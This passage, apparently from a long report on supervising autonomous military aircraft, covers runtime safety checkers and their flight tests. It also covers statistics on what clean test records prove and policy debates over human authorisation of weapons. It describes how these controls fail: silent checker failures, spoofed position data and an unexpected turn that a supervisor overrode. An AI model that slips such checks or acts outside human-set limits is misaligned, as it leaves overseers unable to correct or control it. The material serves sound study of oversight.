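To continue a task without a communications link, an aircraft must already carry a plan. Ceder (2026) reports in *Navy successfully tests new autonomous aircraft feature aimed at simplifying mission planning* that in September 2026 the US Navy tested a way to connect its existing planning tools to autonomous aircraft. Planners sent an MQ-20 a plan setting out what to do and when, and watched the aircraft follow it. This is a necessary step towards flying without a link, but following a stored plan is much easier than coping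 when that plan no longer fits.

### Operating limits and a separate checker

Fallbacks cover situations that someone foresaw. Operating limits restrict where and when the aircraft may fly, how it may manoeuvre and what actions it may take, regardless of its software's output. In the example, each aircraft might have to stay within a marked area, keep at least three kilometres from any friendly aircraft, leave by the fortieth minute and have valid human authorisation before releasing a weapon.

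The software that plans a search may be too complex to verify completely, especially if it includes a neural network. Engineers can instead use runtime assurance, which places a much smaller program between that software and the flight controls. This program compares each command with the limits and either passes it on or replaces it with a safe one. Automatic ground collision avoidance works similarly, with the pilot in place of the complex software.

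A checker has to act well before the aircraft reaches a boundary, because a fast aircraft can't turn on the spot. The radius of a level turn is:

radius = speed² ÷ (g × tan(bank angle))

Here g is the acceleration of gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. At 250 metres per second and a bank of 60 degrees, the radius is 3.7 kilometres. If the aircraft needs 3 seconds to roll into the turn, it covers another 750 metres first. A checker that keeps the aircraft from crossing a boundary straight ahead must therefore begin the turn about 4.4 kilometres before it. With a gentler bank of 45 degrees, the radius alone is 6.4 kilometres.

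Control barrier functions are a mathematical way to make the aircraft give way gradually instead of waiting until the last moment. The designer chooses a number, h, that is positive while the aircraft is safe and zero at the limit, such as its distance from a missile battery's range. The checker then accepts only commands that satisfy:

rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

The constant α sets how quickly the aircraft may use up its remaining margin. Suppose α is 0.02 per second. With 12.5 kilometres left, the aircraft may approach the limit at up to 0.25 kilometres per second, its full speed, so the checker does nothing. With 5 kilometres left, it may approach at only 0.1 kilometres per second, so at full speed it must already be flying at least 66 degrees away from the direct line to the limit. At the limit, it can only fly along the edge or away from it. Among the commands that satisfy the inequality,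 the software picks the one nearest to the command the pilot or the planning software gave.

### Automatic avoidance in a simulator

*Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews*, by Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues, compared this kind of avoidance with plain waypoint following in a simulator study at the Georgia Institute of Technology. Twenty-eight people, aged 23 on average, each played an intelligence analyst aboard an aircraft that flew itself. They had to identify armed ships hiding among fishing and cargo vessels along a coast. Flying within an armed ship's range damaged the aircraft.

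With waypoint following, the aircraft flew a fixed search pattern, and the analyst had to set a new waypoint whenever the pattern led towards danger. With automatic avoidance, path-planning software and control barrier functions steered the aircraft around the armed ships. Participants aimed to finish quickly and with little damage, and the researchers weighted the two goals equally.

When there were few ships, damage was low with either automatic avoidance or waypoints. When there were more and faster ships, automatic avoidance reduced damage but lengthened the missions. It also made results more consistent. The middle half of the scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, spanned 0.057 with avoidance and 0.163 with waypoints. However, that range excludes the worst quarter of results, where a rare failure of the avoidance software would appear.

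Each armed ship adds another inequality, and when several danger zones overlap or close in together, there may be no command that satisfies them all. When this happened, the aircraft flew on into the danger zone without warning. Participants who didn't notice and reroute it took damage, and later told the researchers they trusted the aircraft less.

With many ships, 70.3% of participants correctly answered a question about the situation when they used waypoints, but only 44.4% did with avoidance. Agbeyibor and colleagues suggest that people relied too heavily on the automation or had too much to do. Some of the gap may also come from differences in the questions. One example for the waypoint condition asked how many red targets had appeared, while one for avoidance asked which quarter of the area had the fewest ships. Eye tracking showed that people looked at the control station just as much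 in both conditions.

The silent failure matters more to a designer than the awareness score. A checker that can't find a safe command should immediately raise an alarm and carry out a manoeuvre that engineers prepared for that case. The equal weighting of time and damage also needs reconsidering for uncrewed aircraft, because a commander may accept more risk to a machine than to a crew in order to find a launcher before it leaves.

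### Limits tested on a fighter

A checker designed around a prepared escape has flown on the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force uses to test autonomy. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) describe the system, called Guardrails, in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*. Its software keeps predicting what would happen if the aircraft began a level 180-degree turn now. As long as that turn would stay within every limit, the aircraft still has a way out. As the margin shrinks, the software mixes the pilot's command with the command for the turn:

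command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × safe command

The automation's share of control, λ, is close to zero far from any limit and reaches one at the edge. When λ is 0.5, the aircraft averages the two commands, so it pulls 3 g if the pilot asks for 4 g and the safe turn needs 2 g. A pilot who turns away from the limit soon gets full control back.

In September 2024, the team flew 14 test points over five flights. A human pilot stood in for untrustworthy software and tried to break limits on height, position and acceleration. In one test, the pilot tried to fly below a floor of 18,700 feet and above a ceiling of 22,700 feet, but the aircraft stayed between them. In another, the pilot kept trying to roll towards a forbidden area for about 25 seconds while the aircraft flew along the area's edge.

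However, the aircraft exceeded its acceleration limits by fractions of a g, because the checker limited the command and the real aircraft overshot it slightly. It also bobbed near the height limits as control shifted back and forth. The guarantee is based on a simplified model that treats the aircraft as a point and ignores wind. Singletary also runs a company that develops such safety systems. Still, surviving an attack by a determined pilot is stronger evidence than ordinary flying would provide.

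In these flights, the checker screened a human's commands. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes an earlier simulation in which a related checker screened commands from a neural network flying a model of the X-62A towards another aircraft. The researchers kept the aircraft within its limits by tuning the checker, which suggests that designers can't simply reuse the same settings on another aircraft.

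A separate checker helps less if it shares data with the software it checks. If jamming shifts Aircraft 2's estimated position by two kilometres, the checker will enforce a boundary that is two kilometres out of place. If there is no independent source of position, the designer can leave a two-kilometre margin on each side, which takes up a tenth of an area 40 kilometres wide.

Checking mission commands does not protect against a faulty autopilot. In April 2026, a YFQ-42A, a CCA prototype, crashed shortly after take-off because its autopilot had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity, according to General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026). Nobody was hurt. The company's president said in Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* that the fault lay in a newly designed autopilot. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A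 Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* explains that the autopilot handles the basics of flight and is separate from the software that plans the mission. A checker that vetted only mission commands would have found nothing to reject, and any safe turn it ordered would have gone through the same faulty autopilot.

### An unexpected turn

An aircraft can stay within every limit and still do something that puzzles its supervisor. Search describes this happening on the first live flight of a CCA using the programme's autonomy software. The aircraft had to hold a height and a speed inside a marked area, and the software chose which way to turn to stay inside. Search was standing by to take over. When the aircraft made what he calls an inappropriate turn, he commanded it to a heading the team had planned beforehand, to reduce the chance of another unexpected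 turn that might have caused a collision.

Search nevertheless argues that crews should not treat every surprise as a fault. In conventional software, an action that nobody programmed is a malfunction, but an autonomous aircraft is useful partly because it can find solutions that its supervisor didn't think of. If a patrol area loses one corner, for example, a human would adjust the route slightly, while the software might cut across to cover more ground. That could be a mistake or a better patrol. Search argues that if the pilot always overrides such choices, the aircraft may be no more useful than a remotely controlled drone.

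He wants the Air Force to write a manual for supervising autonomous software, whatever aircraft it flies in. The manual would rate tasks by how hard they are for the software, which may differ from how hard they are for people. Software trained for close air support in a rectangular area might adapt more easily to a strike mission than to close air support in an oddly shaped area. Simulators would be used to work out how likely each kind of behaviour is under given conditions. The rating would also depend on how much attention the supervisor can spare, since a pilot racing to intercept an enemy might manage one command every five minutes.

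The case for stopping at any surprise is that it may be the first sign that the aircraft has left the conditions in which it was tested. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) examined the hazards of a proposed test in which a neural network, supervised by a checker, would fly one aircraft into formation with another. If the test met conditions the planners had not foreseen, the pilots of both aircraft would take control and end it without first judging whether the network's behavior was sound.

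Judging an action also takes time. Aircraft 2 flies 5.5 kilometres in the 22 seconds that the reconnaissance pilot needs for a considered decision. Search had an expert on call during his tests and acknowledges that a combat crew won't have one.

Which policy is better depends on what each mistake would cost. A supervisor should stop a surprising action if:

chance of a fault × cost of letting it continue > chance that the action is sound × cost of stopping it

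Suppose 5% of surprising turns are faults. Over empty ground, letting a faulty turn continue wastes 5 minutes of searching, while stopping a sound one wastes 2. Letting a surprising turn continue therefore wastes an average of 0.05 × 5 = 0.25 minutes, and stopping it wastes an average of 0.95 × 2 = 1.9, so the pilot should leave the aircraft alone. Close to another crewed aircraft, a faulty turn could kill people. If the planners count that as equal to 1,000 minutes of searching, the average loss from letting the turn continue rises to 50 minutes, and the pilot should stop the turn before investigating it.

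However, stopping a maneuver can be risky because the aircraft's old course may be the dangerous one, as in the earlier missile alert. A stop command therefore has to put the aircraft on a safe course. Search used a heading that its team had chosen in advance. In combat, the software would have to keep updating the safe course.

Search is right about combat, where most surprises over empty ground will be harmless and the pilot has other things to do. During testing, stopping is better, because a test team loses little by ending a run and can replay the surprise in a simulator. The manual can then describe some of the behaviour that is surprising today. A pilot's impression after a few flights won't supply the probabilities that Search says the manual should include.

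### Widening authority in stages

Air forces already grant authority gradually when they train pilots. A student first qualifies to take off, fly and land safely, and learns to fight later. OTH Journal (2019) proposed treating autonomous aircraft the same way, since nobody can exhaustively verify their behaviour in advance.

American work on air combat has roughly followed this path. In the simulated AlphaDogfight contest, software won all five rounds against an experienced F-16 instructor. Moscioni (2025) points out in *Autonomous Drones Will Not Replace Fighter Pilots, They Will Be Their Wingmen* that both sides flew the same type of aircraft and that the human wore a virtual-reality headset and felt none of the physical strain of a real fight. The result justified moving to the next stage of testing, but not use in combat.

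In December 2022, software from the ACE programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, flew the X-62A on 12 flights. The opponents were simulated, so a mistake could not cause a collision with an enemy aircraft. Less than three years earlier, the programme's software had been flying only simulated F-16s, according to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023).

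In 2023, the X-62A flew dogfights against a real, crewed F-16. The team began with defensive manoeuvres before trying nose-to-nose attacks, as Kohler (2024) describes in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. Safety pilots in the X-62A could independently switch off the software but never had to during the dogfights. FlightGlobal notes that a safety pilot is always aboard.

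A safety pilot has limits too. The two fighters came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were just over a second apart, too little time for a pilot to notice an error and take over. At that point, safety depended on the distance the planners had set beforehand and the order of the steps leading up to it.

The X-62A also has an automatic safety trip. An official on one of the projects told the Air Force Research Laboratory that the trip was the key to testing quickly, because engineers could change the software and fly it again within hours without raising new safety concerns. The trip and the pilots protected the aircraft even if the new software was bad.

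Later tests added harder tasks. According to Aerospace America, students at the Air Force's test pilot school worked with Lockheed Martin in 2025 to train software to evade missiles, using simplified simulations with randomly varied conditions before flying it live. Varying the conditions makes the software less likely to learn the quirks of one simulator. In 2026, software steered the X-62A towards crewed jets using live data from an infrared sensor, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*. The infrared data matters because a real sensor is noisy in ways that a simulated one may not be.

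Unlike the X-62A, CCAs have no safety pilot aboard. A person on the ground can take over only while the link works, so success on the X-62A is weak evidence of how an uncrewed aircraft will behave after losing contact.

The reconnaissance team could widen one kind of authority at a time. Here are possible stages for letting Aircraft 2 turn away from a missile battery:

| Stage | What Aircraft 2 may do | What can stop a mistake |
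|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Turn in thousands of varied scenarios | Nothing is at risk |
| Test aircraft with a crew | Turn away from simulated batteries | Safety pilot and checker |
| Uncrewed, over an empty range | Turn after a 15-second veto period | Ground pilot and checker |
| Uncrewed, link deliberately cut | Turn, then follow the lost-link rule | Checker only |
| Exercise with other aircraft | Turn without asking | Checker, and separate heights for each aircraft |

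It is better to learn how the fallback works over an empty range than over a defended area, but the fourth stage is easy to leave out because deliberately cutting the link to an expensive aircraft feels reckless. Colonel Timothy Helfrich told Breaking Defense that the response to the YFQ-42A crash supported the Air Force's choice to accept risk in testing instead of in operations. That reasoning is sound for an aircraft with nobody aboard, though an officer in charge of such a programme would be expected to defend it.

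### What a clean record proves

To move from one stage to the next, the team needs to know how often the aircraft might fail. Suppose it flies n independent trials without a failure. If the true chance of failure on each trial is p, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p that would make such a clean record only 5% likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

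After 300 trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the aircraft's failure rate is about 3 ÷ 300, or 1%. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. An aircraft that failed 1% of the time would get through 300 trials without a failure only about 4.9% of the time. The trials support a failure rate below 1%, but they don't prove that it is zero or close to zero.

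| Clean trials in a row | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 14 | 19% |
| 27 | 10.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% |

(The first two figures use the exact equation, because the shortcut is slightly too high for small numbers.)

Guardrails passed all 14 of its test points. If these were random trials, the failure rate could still be as high as 19%. A pilot who tries to break the limits will find weaknesses faster than ordinary flying would, so this figure may overstate the risk in ordinary flying. But the test points differed from each other and some came from the same flight, so the passes are weaker evidence than 14 random trials would be. DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* reports that the infrared tests included 27 intercepts over eight flights. Even if every intercept succeeded, the failure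 rate could be as high as one in ten.

A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7 ÷ n, so the team would need about 470 trials to support the same 1% bound. The team must not quietly discard the failed run and keep counting.

Whether a 1% failure rate is acceptable depends on how serious the failure is and how often the aircraft fly. If each of the four reconnaissance aircraft has a 1% chance of failing on a mission, at least one will fail on about 4% of missions. A fleet of 500 aircraft flying once a day would average five failures a day. That might be tolerable for a missed search leg, but not for a collision with a crewed fighter. To support a claimed rate of one in 100,000, the team would need 300,000 flights without a failure, which is too many for any test programme.

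Simulators can run that many trials, but the bound then applies to the simulator. If its designers left out a kind of jamming, even 300,000 runs won't show how the aircraft responds to it. Live flights are useful mainly for checking the simulator's accuracy. A team can fly 50 of the simulated scenarios with a real aircraft and see whether it behaves as predicted.

Trials also have to be independent. If the 300 consist of 30 scenarios flown ten times each, and the software does the same thing every time, the team has only 30 separate results and the bound is about 10%.

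### New conditions and software updates

The bound covers only the conditions in which the team tested. Suppose all 300 trials took place without jamming, but one real mission in ten involves jamming. The trials place no limit on failures in those missions, so the overall failure rate could be as high as 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 100%, or 10.9%. It will probably be much lower, but the 300 trials don't show that. An enemy will also look for the untested conditions and create them.

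Updates also weaken the evidence, because the trials tested software that the aircraft no longer uses. Search notes that even perfect training data can't protect an aircraft from a bug in the latest update. Kohler reports that the X-62A team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights, so nobody can treat those flights as tests of a single program. By December 2024, according to Moscioni, the X-62A had flown more than 20 times with at least 12 different pieces of AI software. That is roughly two flights each, and two flights without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of up to 78%.

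Fast updates are still useful on a test aircraft. During the missile-evasion project, Lockheed Martin said its engineers tested updates within hours and were confident in them when they sent them to the X-62A, as The Aviationist (2026) reports. A safety pilot on that aircraft could take over if an update was faulty. In a combat fleet, a faulty update would put the same fault into every aircraft at once.

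How much of the earlier test evidence still applies after a change depends on what changed. If engineers alter only the map colours in the cockpit and can show that nothing else changed, the earlier flight trials still count. They may not count after a neural network is retrained, because retraining can change the aircraft's behaviour in situations the engineers didn't intend to affect.

If an update retrains the software Aircraft 2 uses to recognise missile radars, the team can rerun its simulated scenarios overnight and compare each turn with the previous version's. Until Aircraft 2 has also repeated the live trials, it goes back to proposing turns and allowing 15 seconds for a veto. Earlier test results for its lost-link rule and its checker still count if neither has changed, but the team should try again to make the aircraft break its limits, because the new software may strain them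 in new ways.

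## Deciding who authorises the use of weapons

A good test record may justify letting Aircraft 2 turn away from a missile battery without asking, but it doesn't settle whether Aircraft 4, which carries the reconnaissance team's two missiles, may attack the battery. A needless turn wastes a few minutes of search time, while a missile that hits the wrong vehicle may kill civilians. Designers also have less freedom over weapons than over routes and displays, because law, doctrine and national policy limit who may authorise an attack.

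### The four steps of an attack

An engagement is an attack on a particular target. It has four steps: identifying objects, choosing which of them to attack, giving permission for the attack, and releasing the weapon.

Releasing the weapon is usually the least important step, although it gets the most attention. In the Australian missile test, once the operator had authorised the shot, it made little difference whether a person or a computer launched the missile.

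Identification and choice matter more, because they determine what the person giving permission sees. Suppose Aircraft 1's software examines 200 vehicles and shows the pilot the three that it labels as missile launchers. The pilot can refuse all three, which may prevent a wrong attack. But the pilot never sees the other 197, and so can't tell whether the software missed a launcher, or labelled one fuel lorry correctly and an identical one as a launcher.

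A human can decide at three different times:

| When the human decides | In the example | What the human knows | If the human says nothing in flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the mission | A commander permits attacks on one type of missile radar, inside a marked box, for ten minutes | Maps and intelligence, but not the particular radar | The attack goes ahead |
| For each target | The pilot studies the picture of a suspected launcher and approves or refuses | The evidence about this target | No attack |
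| By veto | Aircraft 4 announces an attack, and the pilot has 20 seconds to stop it | The same evidence, if there is time to look at it | The attack goes ahead |

*Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can select and engage targets without human intervention once a human has activated it. Its operator may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. Aircraft 4 fits this description if it acts on the commander's permission alone, but not if the pilot approves each target.

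The veto is harder to classify because a pilot who lets the 20 seconds run out could have intervened. Lawyers and officials have not settled such questions. Tan (2026) observes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

### What American policy requires

The main American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, last revised in 2023. It requires reviews of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to ensure that their design lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't require a human to approve every target.

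The phrase has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). A commander who marks an area on a map before take-off and a pilot who studies an image of one vehicle have both exercised judgement about the use of force. The wording does not specify how many targets one decision may cover, how long before the weapon is used the decision may be made, or how much the person must know about what is in the target area.

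There is a case for leaving the wording vague, because a ship defending itself against missiles and an aircraft hunting vehicles near a town need different arrangements, and no single fixed rule would suit both well. But vague wording gives an official reviewing Aircraft 4 no definite standard to apply. It can work if the approval for each weapon specifies who decides each step, on what evidence and in how much time.

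In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine, the official procedures by which American forces decide what to attack. It didn't publish the new text, but Bloomberg News reviewed it, and NDTV carried Bloomberg's report. A new chapter on the future describes a change from current systems, in which a human initiates actions, to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of warfare and the progress of adversaries "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

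The same document warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight. It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply them. It holds commanders responsible for complying with the law of war, whatever automated tools they use.

When Bloomberg asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official replied that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI doesn't autonomously select or strike targets. This can be reconciled with the doctrine, because the official was describing the present and the doctrine concerns the future. But a human who monitors actions that a machine initiates is on the loop rather than in it. If American forces adopt systems that work this way, the official's assurance will apply only to decisions that someone still classes as critical. In the example, Aircraft 1's choice of which three vehicles to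 show the pilot might not be classed as critical.

In June, President Trump directed the military to speed up its use of AI (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). According to Bloomberg, a presidential memorandum that month gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, so the deadline fell in September. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have announced a new directive by early December. It may have missed the deadline or finished the work without telling the public, as it did with the doctrine. Anyone designing a CCA for the US Air Force has to work with the 2023 wording and expect it to change.

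The Pentagon has set firmer dates for its new Autonomous Warfare Command, which is meant to speed up the use of autonomous systems. Under a memo of 30 November, the command is to begin operating by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). If Congress doesn't pass the necessary legislation, the defence secretary is expected to delegate powers he already has, according to the memo.

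### The Senate committee's more detailed rules

On 10 June, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defence bill that tries to spell out what human judgement requires. It would keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and add "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". According to the Arms Control Association, human operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon and intervene or end its action, and a fail-safe mechanism would have to allow manual control. The weapon would also have to give its controllers enough data to monitor it, and keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets.

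The draft would also write the directive's review process into law, create a database of failures and near misses, and forbid autonomous systems and AI from making any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The committee still largely endorsed the Pentagon's embrace of lethal autonomous weapons and urged it to "maximize uses" of the technology.

These conditions are easier to test than "appropriate levels". An evaluator can check whether a supervisor can stop an attack and measure how long it takes. But nobody can stop Aircraft 4 by radio once its link has failed. It might still meet the condition if its permission to attack expired automatically whenever the signal stopped.

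The committee assigned testing to the Pentagon's operational test office, which would have to check that weapons work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. But the Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

The provisions had not become law by early December, mostly for reasons unrelated to autonomy. A vote to begin the Senate debate failed by 50 to 46 on 14 July, as Democrats objected to military action against Iran and the size of the budget. On 22 July the House passed its own bill, which includes a programme for reporting AI incidents (MeriTalk, *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*). On 3 December the Senate's majority leader took the first procedural step towards a package that might include the defence bill. Negotiators were still working on it (Richman, 2026, *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote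 On Megabill That Includes NDAA*), and the committee's wording could still change or be dropped.

### Britain, Germany and France

British policy since 2022 has required human involvement appropriate to the context whenever a weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets. In May 2026 Al Carns, the armed forces minister, told the Financial Times that it must be possible to remove the human when necessary, because Britain's adversaries will not follow the same restrictions. He said this was consistent with the policy, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Βρετανία* (2026), a Greek report on the interview. If he was right, the policy permits much more than most readers would expect from the words "human involvement".

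Cole and Wilkinson (2026) write in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* that by October a new government had strengthened its commitment to military AI. Luke Pollard, the minister for defence readiness and industry, has since told Parliament that humans must remain responsible and accountable for decisions to use force. According to UA.News' *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document*, he also wants humans involved in the use of weapons that detect, select and engage targets.

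These statements are about weapons in general. BAE's Typhoon concept gives a better idea of how they might apply to combat aircraft. The pilot authorises attacks by drawing a rectangle, so a human is involved, but only before anyone knows what the targets will be.

In 2022, France, Germany and five other European countries proposed at the UN talks on autonomous weapons to outlaw those that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and to regulate the rest. An uncrewed aircraft that takes orders from a fighter pilot could fall into the regulated group even if its software picked the targets. The proposal therefore leaves largely open which uncrewed aircraft may fly beside a French or German fighter.

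### The Red Cross and the UN conference

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a binding treaty that prohibits some autonomous weapons and restricts the others. In a working paper for the UN talks in August, the ICRC (2026) proposed banning those that target people directly. It also wants to ban those whose effects nobody can predict. The others could attack only "military objectives by nature", things that are military in themselves, such as a missile battery. A bridge or a civilian lorry can become a lawful target because of how an army uses it, but recognising the object is not enough to tell how it is being used.

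The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its protocols already cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In September 2026, after three years' work, its expert group agreed on elements for a possible instrument. The text affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgement, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). But Russia, the United States and other states insisted on changes, and the final version no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

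Governments also interpret the remaining wording differently. According to a UN transcript, Turkey stated for the record that references to control and judgement don't require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. Under that interpretation, a commander's decision before the flight might be enough.

The convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Its members gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether to make it legally binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the mandate uses the word "develop" because some delegations had objected to "negotiate".

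About 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention works by consensus, so a single objection could have blocked the plan. The UN's disarmament chief called the result a significant achievement, while the ICRC called it a missed opportunity. For anyone building an aircraft now, the existing laws of war apply, and a treaty written specifically for autonomous weapons remains years away.

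### Human approval of every target

The case for having a person approve every target starts from the existing laws of war, which require an attacker to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions. Whether an attack meets these requirements depends on what surrounds the target at the time. Software that recognises only launchers cannot distinguish a launcher in an empty field from one beside a full bus.

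A person can refuse to authorise an attack for a reason that no programmer thought of. A software fault can recur in every aircraft running the same version, whereas a pilot's mistake affects only one attack.

The best objection to requiring human approval for each use of weapons is that automation bias easily turns approval into a formality. Even a careful supervisor can run out of time. If 40 possible targets appear within ten minutes, judging each for 22 seconds takes almost 15 minutes. An enemy could also protect everything within range of a good jammer, because requests for approval would not reach the pilot.

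Much of this supports giving the pilot better evidence and fewer requests. It supports dropping the requirement for the pilot's approval only where a missed attack would do more harm than a wrong one, which seems unlikely when a launcher will stay parked for ten minutes.

### Human-set limits with a veto

Others argue that humans should decide mainly before the flight, when they have maps, legal advisers and time to think. A commander would set the types of target, the area, the period and the number of weapons, and the veto would then serve as a last check.

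The size of the area can matter more than the veto. Suppose the search area, 60 by 40 kilometres, contains one civilian vehicle for every two square kilometres, and the software mistakes one vehicle in 500 for a launcher. On average, it would misidentify 2.4 of the 1,200 vehicles in the whole area, but only 0.1 of the 50 vehicles in a box 10 by 10 kilometres. Loading one missile instead of two reduces the possible harm further, and neither limit takes the pilot's attention during the flight.

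However, who and what is inside the box can change after the commander draws it. Half an hour later, a line of cars carrying refugees may drive in. The veto is meant to let the pilot stop an attack in such cases, but a pilot who is busy with an enemy fighter and misses the notice has in effect allowed the attack.

This objection is serious when the area is a large stretch of farmland and the period is open-ended. It is much weaker for a small patch of sea over five minutes, if radar has shown that no civilian ships are there. People who argue about limits in general tend to have one of these cases in mind.

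### Delegation when speed or jamming leaves no alternative

Refusing to delegate can also get people killed. If a crewed fighter is under attack and nobody has time to approve a shot, the pilot may die because approval was required. Hawley accepted Patriot's automatic mode against mass missile attacks for a similar reason. Jamming strengthens the case for delegating, because it can cut off the human operator even when there is plenty of time. Drones that always turned back when jammed would work only against an enemy unprepared to jam them. AI-guided drones in Ukraine increasingly choose their own targets when Russian jamming prevents direct control, according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026).

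The argument that human approval takes too long applies only to narrow defensive actions. Jamming needs a different answer because losing the link to a supervisor doesn't make a decision urgent. The aircraft can often leave and come back.

If a rule gives the software more authority when the link fails, an enemy can trigger the change by jamming the link. The enemy could do this near a town, where a human is most needed. A safer rule reduces the aircraft's authority when it loses contact, apart from exceptions that a commander has written down and tested.

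Carns's point about adversaries is true, but it doesn't settle the matter. The laws of war bind Britain whether or not its enemy obeys them. An opponent may also be willing to accept more mistakes without gaining a military advantage from them.

### A legal ban on some weapons

Supporters of a ban doubt that armed forces will keep to flexible standards under pressure. American, British and draft UN texts all refer to "appropriate" human judgement or involvement, and each government decides what that means for its own weapons. If every state relaxes its rules because it expects others to, all may end up with weapons that none would have chosen. A shared ban would remove some of the pressure to relax those rules. The UN human rights office adds that, without a ban, autonomous weapons that target people could spread to armed groups and criminals.

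The hardest problem is checking compliance. An inspector can examine a laser or a mine, but whether an uncrewed aircraft needs a pilot's approval to fire may depend on one software setting that an update could quickly change. A ban on unpredictable weapons would also require governments to agree on what failure rate counts as predictable, because no number of successful trials can prove that a weapon never fails.

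A ban is weaker when compliance is hard to inspect, but it is not useless. A government that signs one has to tell its own engineers and officers to obey it, and they can refuse orders that break it. The ICRC's ban on targeting people has the further advantage that it would not hinder a team like the one in the example, which is looking for launchers and radars. The restriction to targets that are military objectives by nature would affect the team more directly.

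### A radar and a failing link

Aircraft 4 is relaying messages when its warning receiver picks up a radar 35 kilometres ahead. The software compares the signal with its library and estimates an 80% chance that the radar belongs to a missile battery and a 20% chance that it directs civilian flights at a small airfield. Meanwhile, jamming begins to break up the link, and the software predicts that contact will be lost within 15 seconds. The pilot needs 22 seconds for a considered decision, so there is no time for a proper approval.

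If the radar does belong to a battery, its missiles can reach 25 kilometres. Aircraft 4 flies at 0.25 kilometres per second and would come within that range in 40 seconds. It needs 4.4 kilometres to turn away, so it must begin turning within about 22 seconds. The operating limits allow it to do this on its own. The fighter is 75 kilometres from the radar and in no danger from the battery.

| View | May Aircraft 4 attack? | Reason |
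|---|---|---|
| Approval of every target | No | The pilot hasn't approved |
| Limits with a veto | No, even if the radar is inside the commander's box | The pilot can no longer exercise the veto |
| Delegation where there is no alternative | No | Aircraft 4 can turn away, and nobody is in danger |
| A ban on some weapons | No, under the ICRC's restriction | The radar may be civilian |

So all four views lead to the same action. Aircraft 4 turns away, records the signal and its direction, flies towards the fighter until the link returns, and requests a decision. The delay gives the battery time to move or shoot at Aircraft 2, but it puts no pilot in danger.

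The agreement depends on strict versions of the second and third views. Under a looser version, a commander might let the aircraft attack any listed radar in the box, whether or not the veto works. If the 80% figure is accurate, one in five such attacks would hit an airfield radar and perhaps the people working beside it. Anyone who writes such a permission should have to state that error rate in it.

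A change in the facts can reverse the answer. Suppose the fighter is within the battery's range, and Aircraft 4 sees a missile rise towards the fighter from beside the radar. Before the launch, the odds that the radar belonged to a battery rather than an airfield were 4 to 1. If seeing a launch there is 100 times more likely with a battery than with an airfield, the odds rise to 400 to 1, a probability of about 99.8%. The pilot is now too busy to approve anything, and hitting the radar may leave the missile without guidance. A commander can write one sentence in advance that permits an attack on a radar that appears to be guiding a missile at a crewed aircraft. The case for delegation is strong here because the launch has removed most of the doubt and waiting could kill the pilot.

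The link might also fail just after the pilot has approved an attack. The approval should then cover only one object in one place and expire after a fixed time. If it lasts 60 seconds, a lorry moving at 15 metres per second can travel 900 metres before the missile is launched, perhaps into a village. Attacking a radar that hasn't moved is much safer after the same delay. The software should check that the object still matches what the pilot saw, and hold fire if it doesn't.

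### Who answers for a wrong attack

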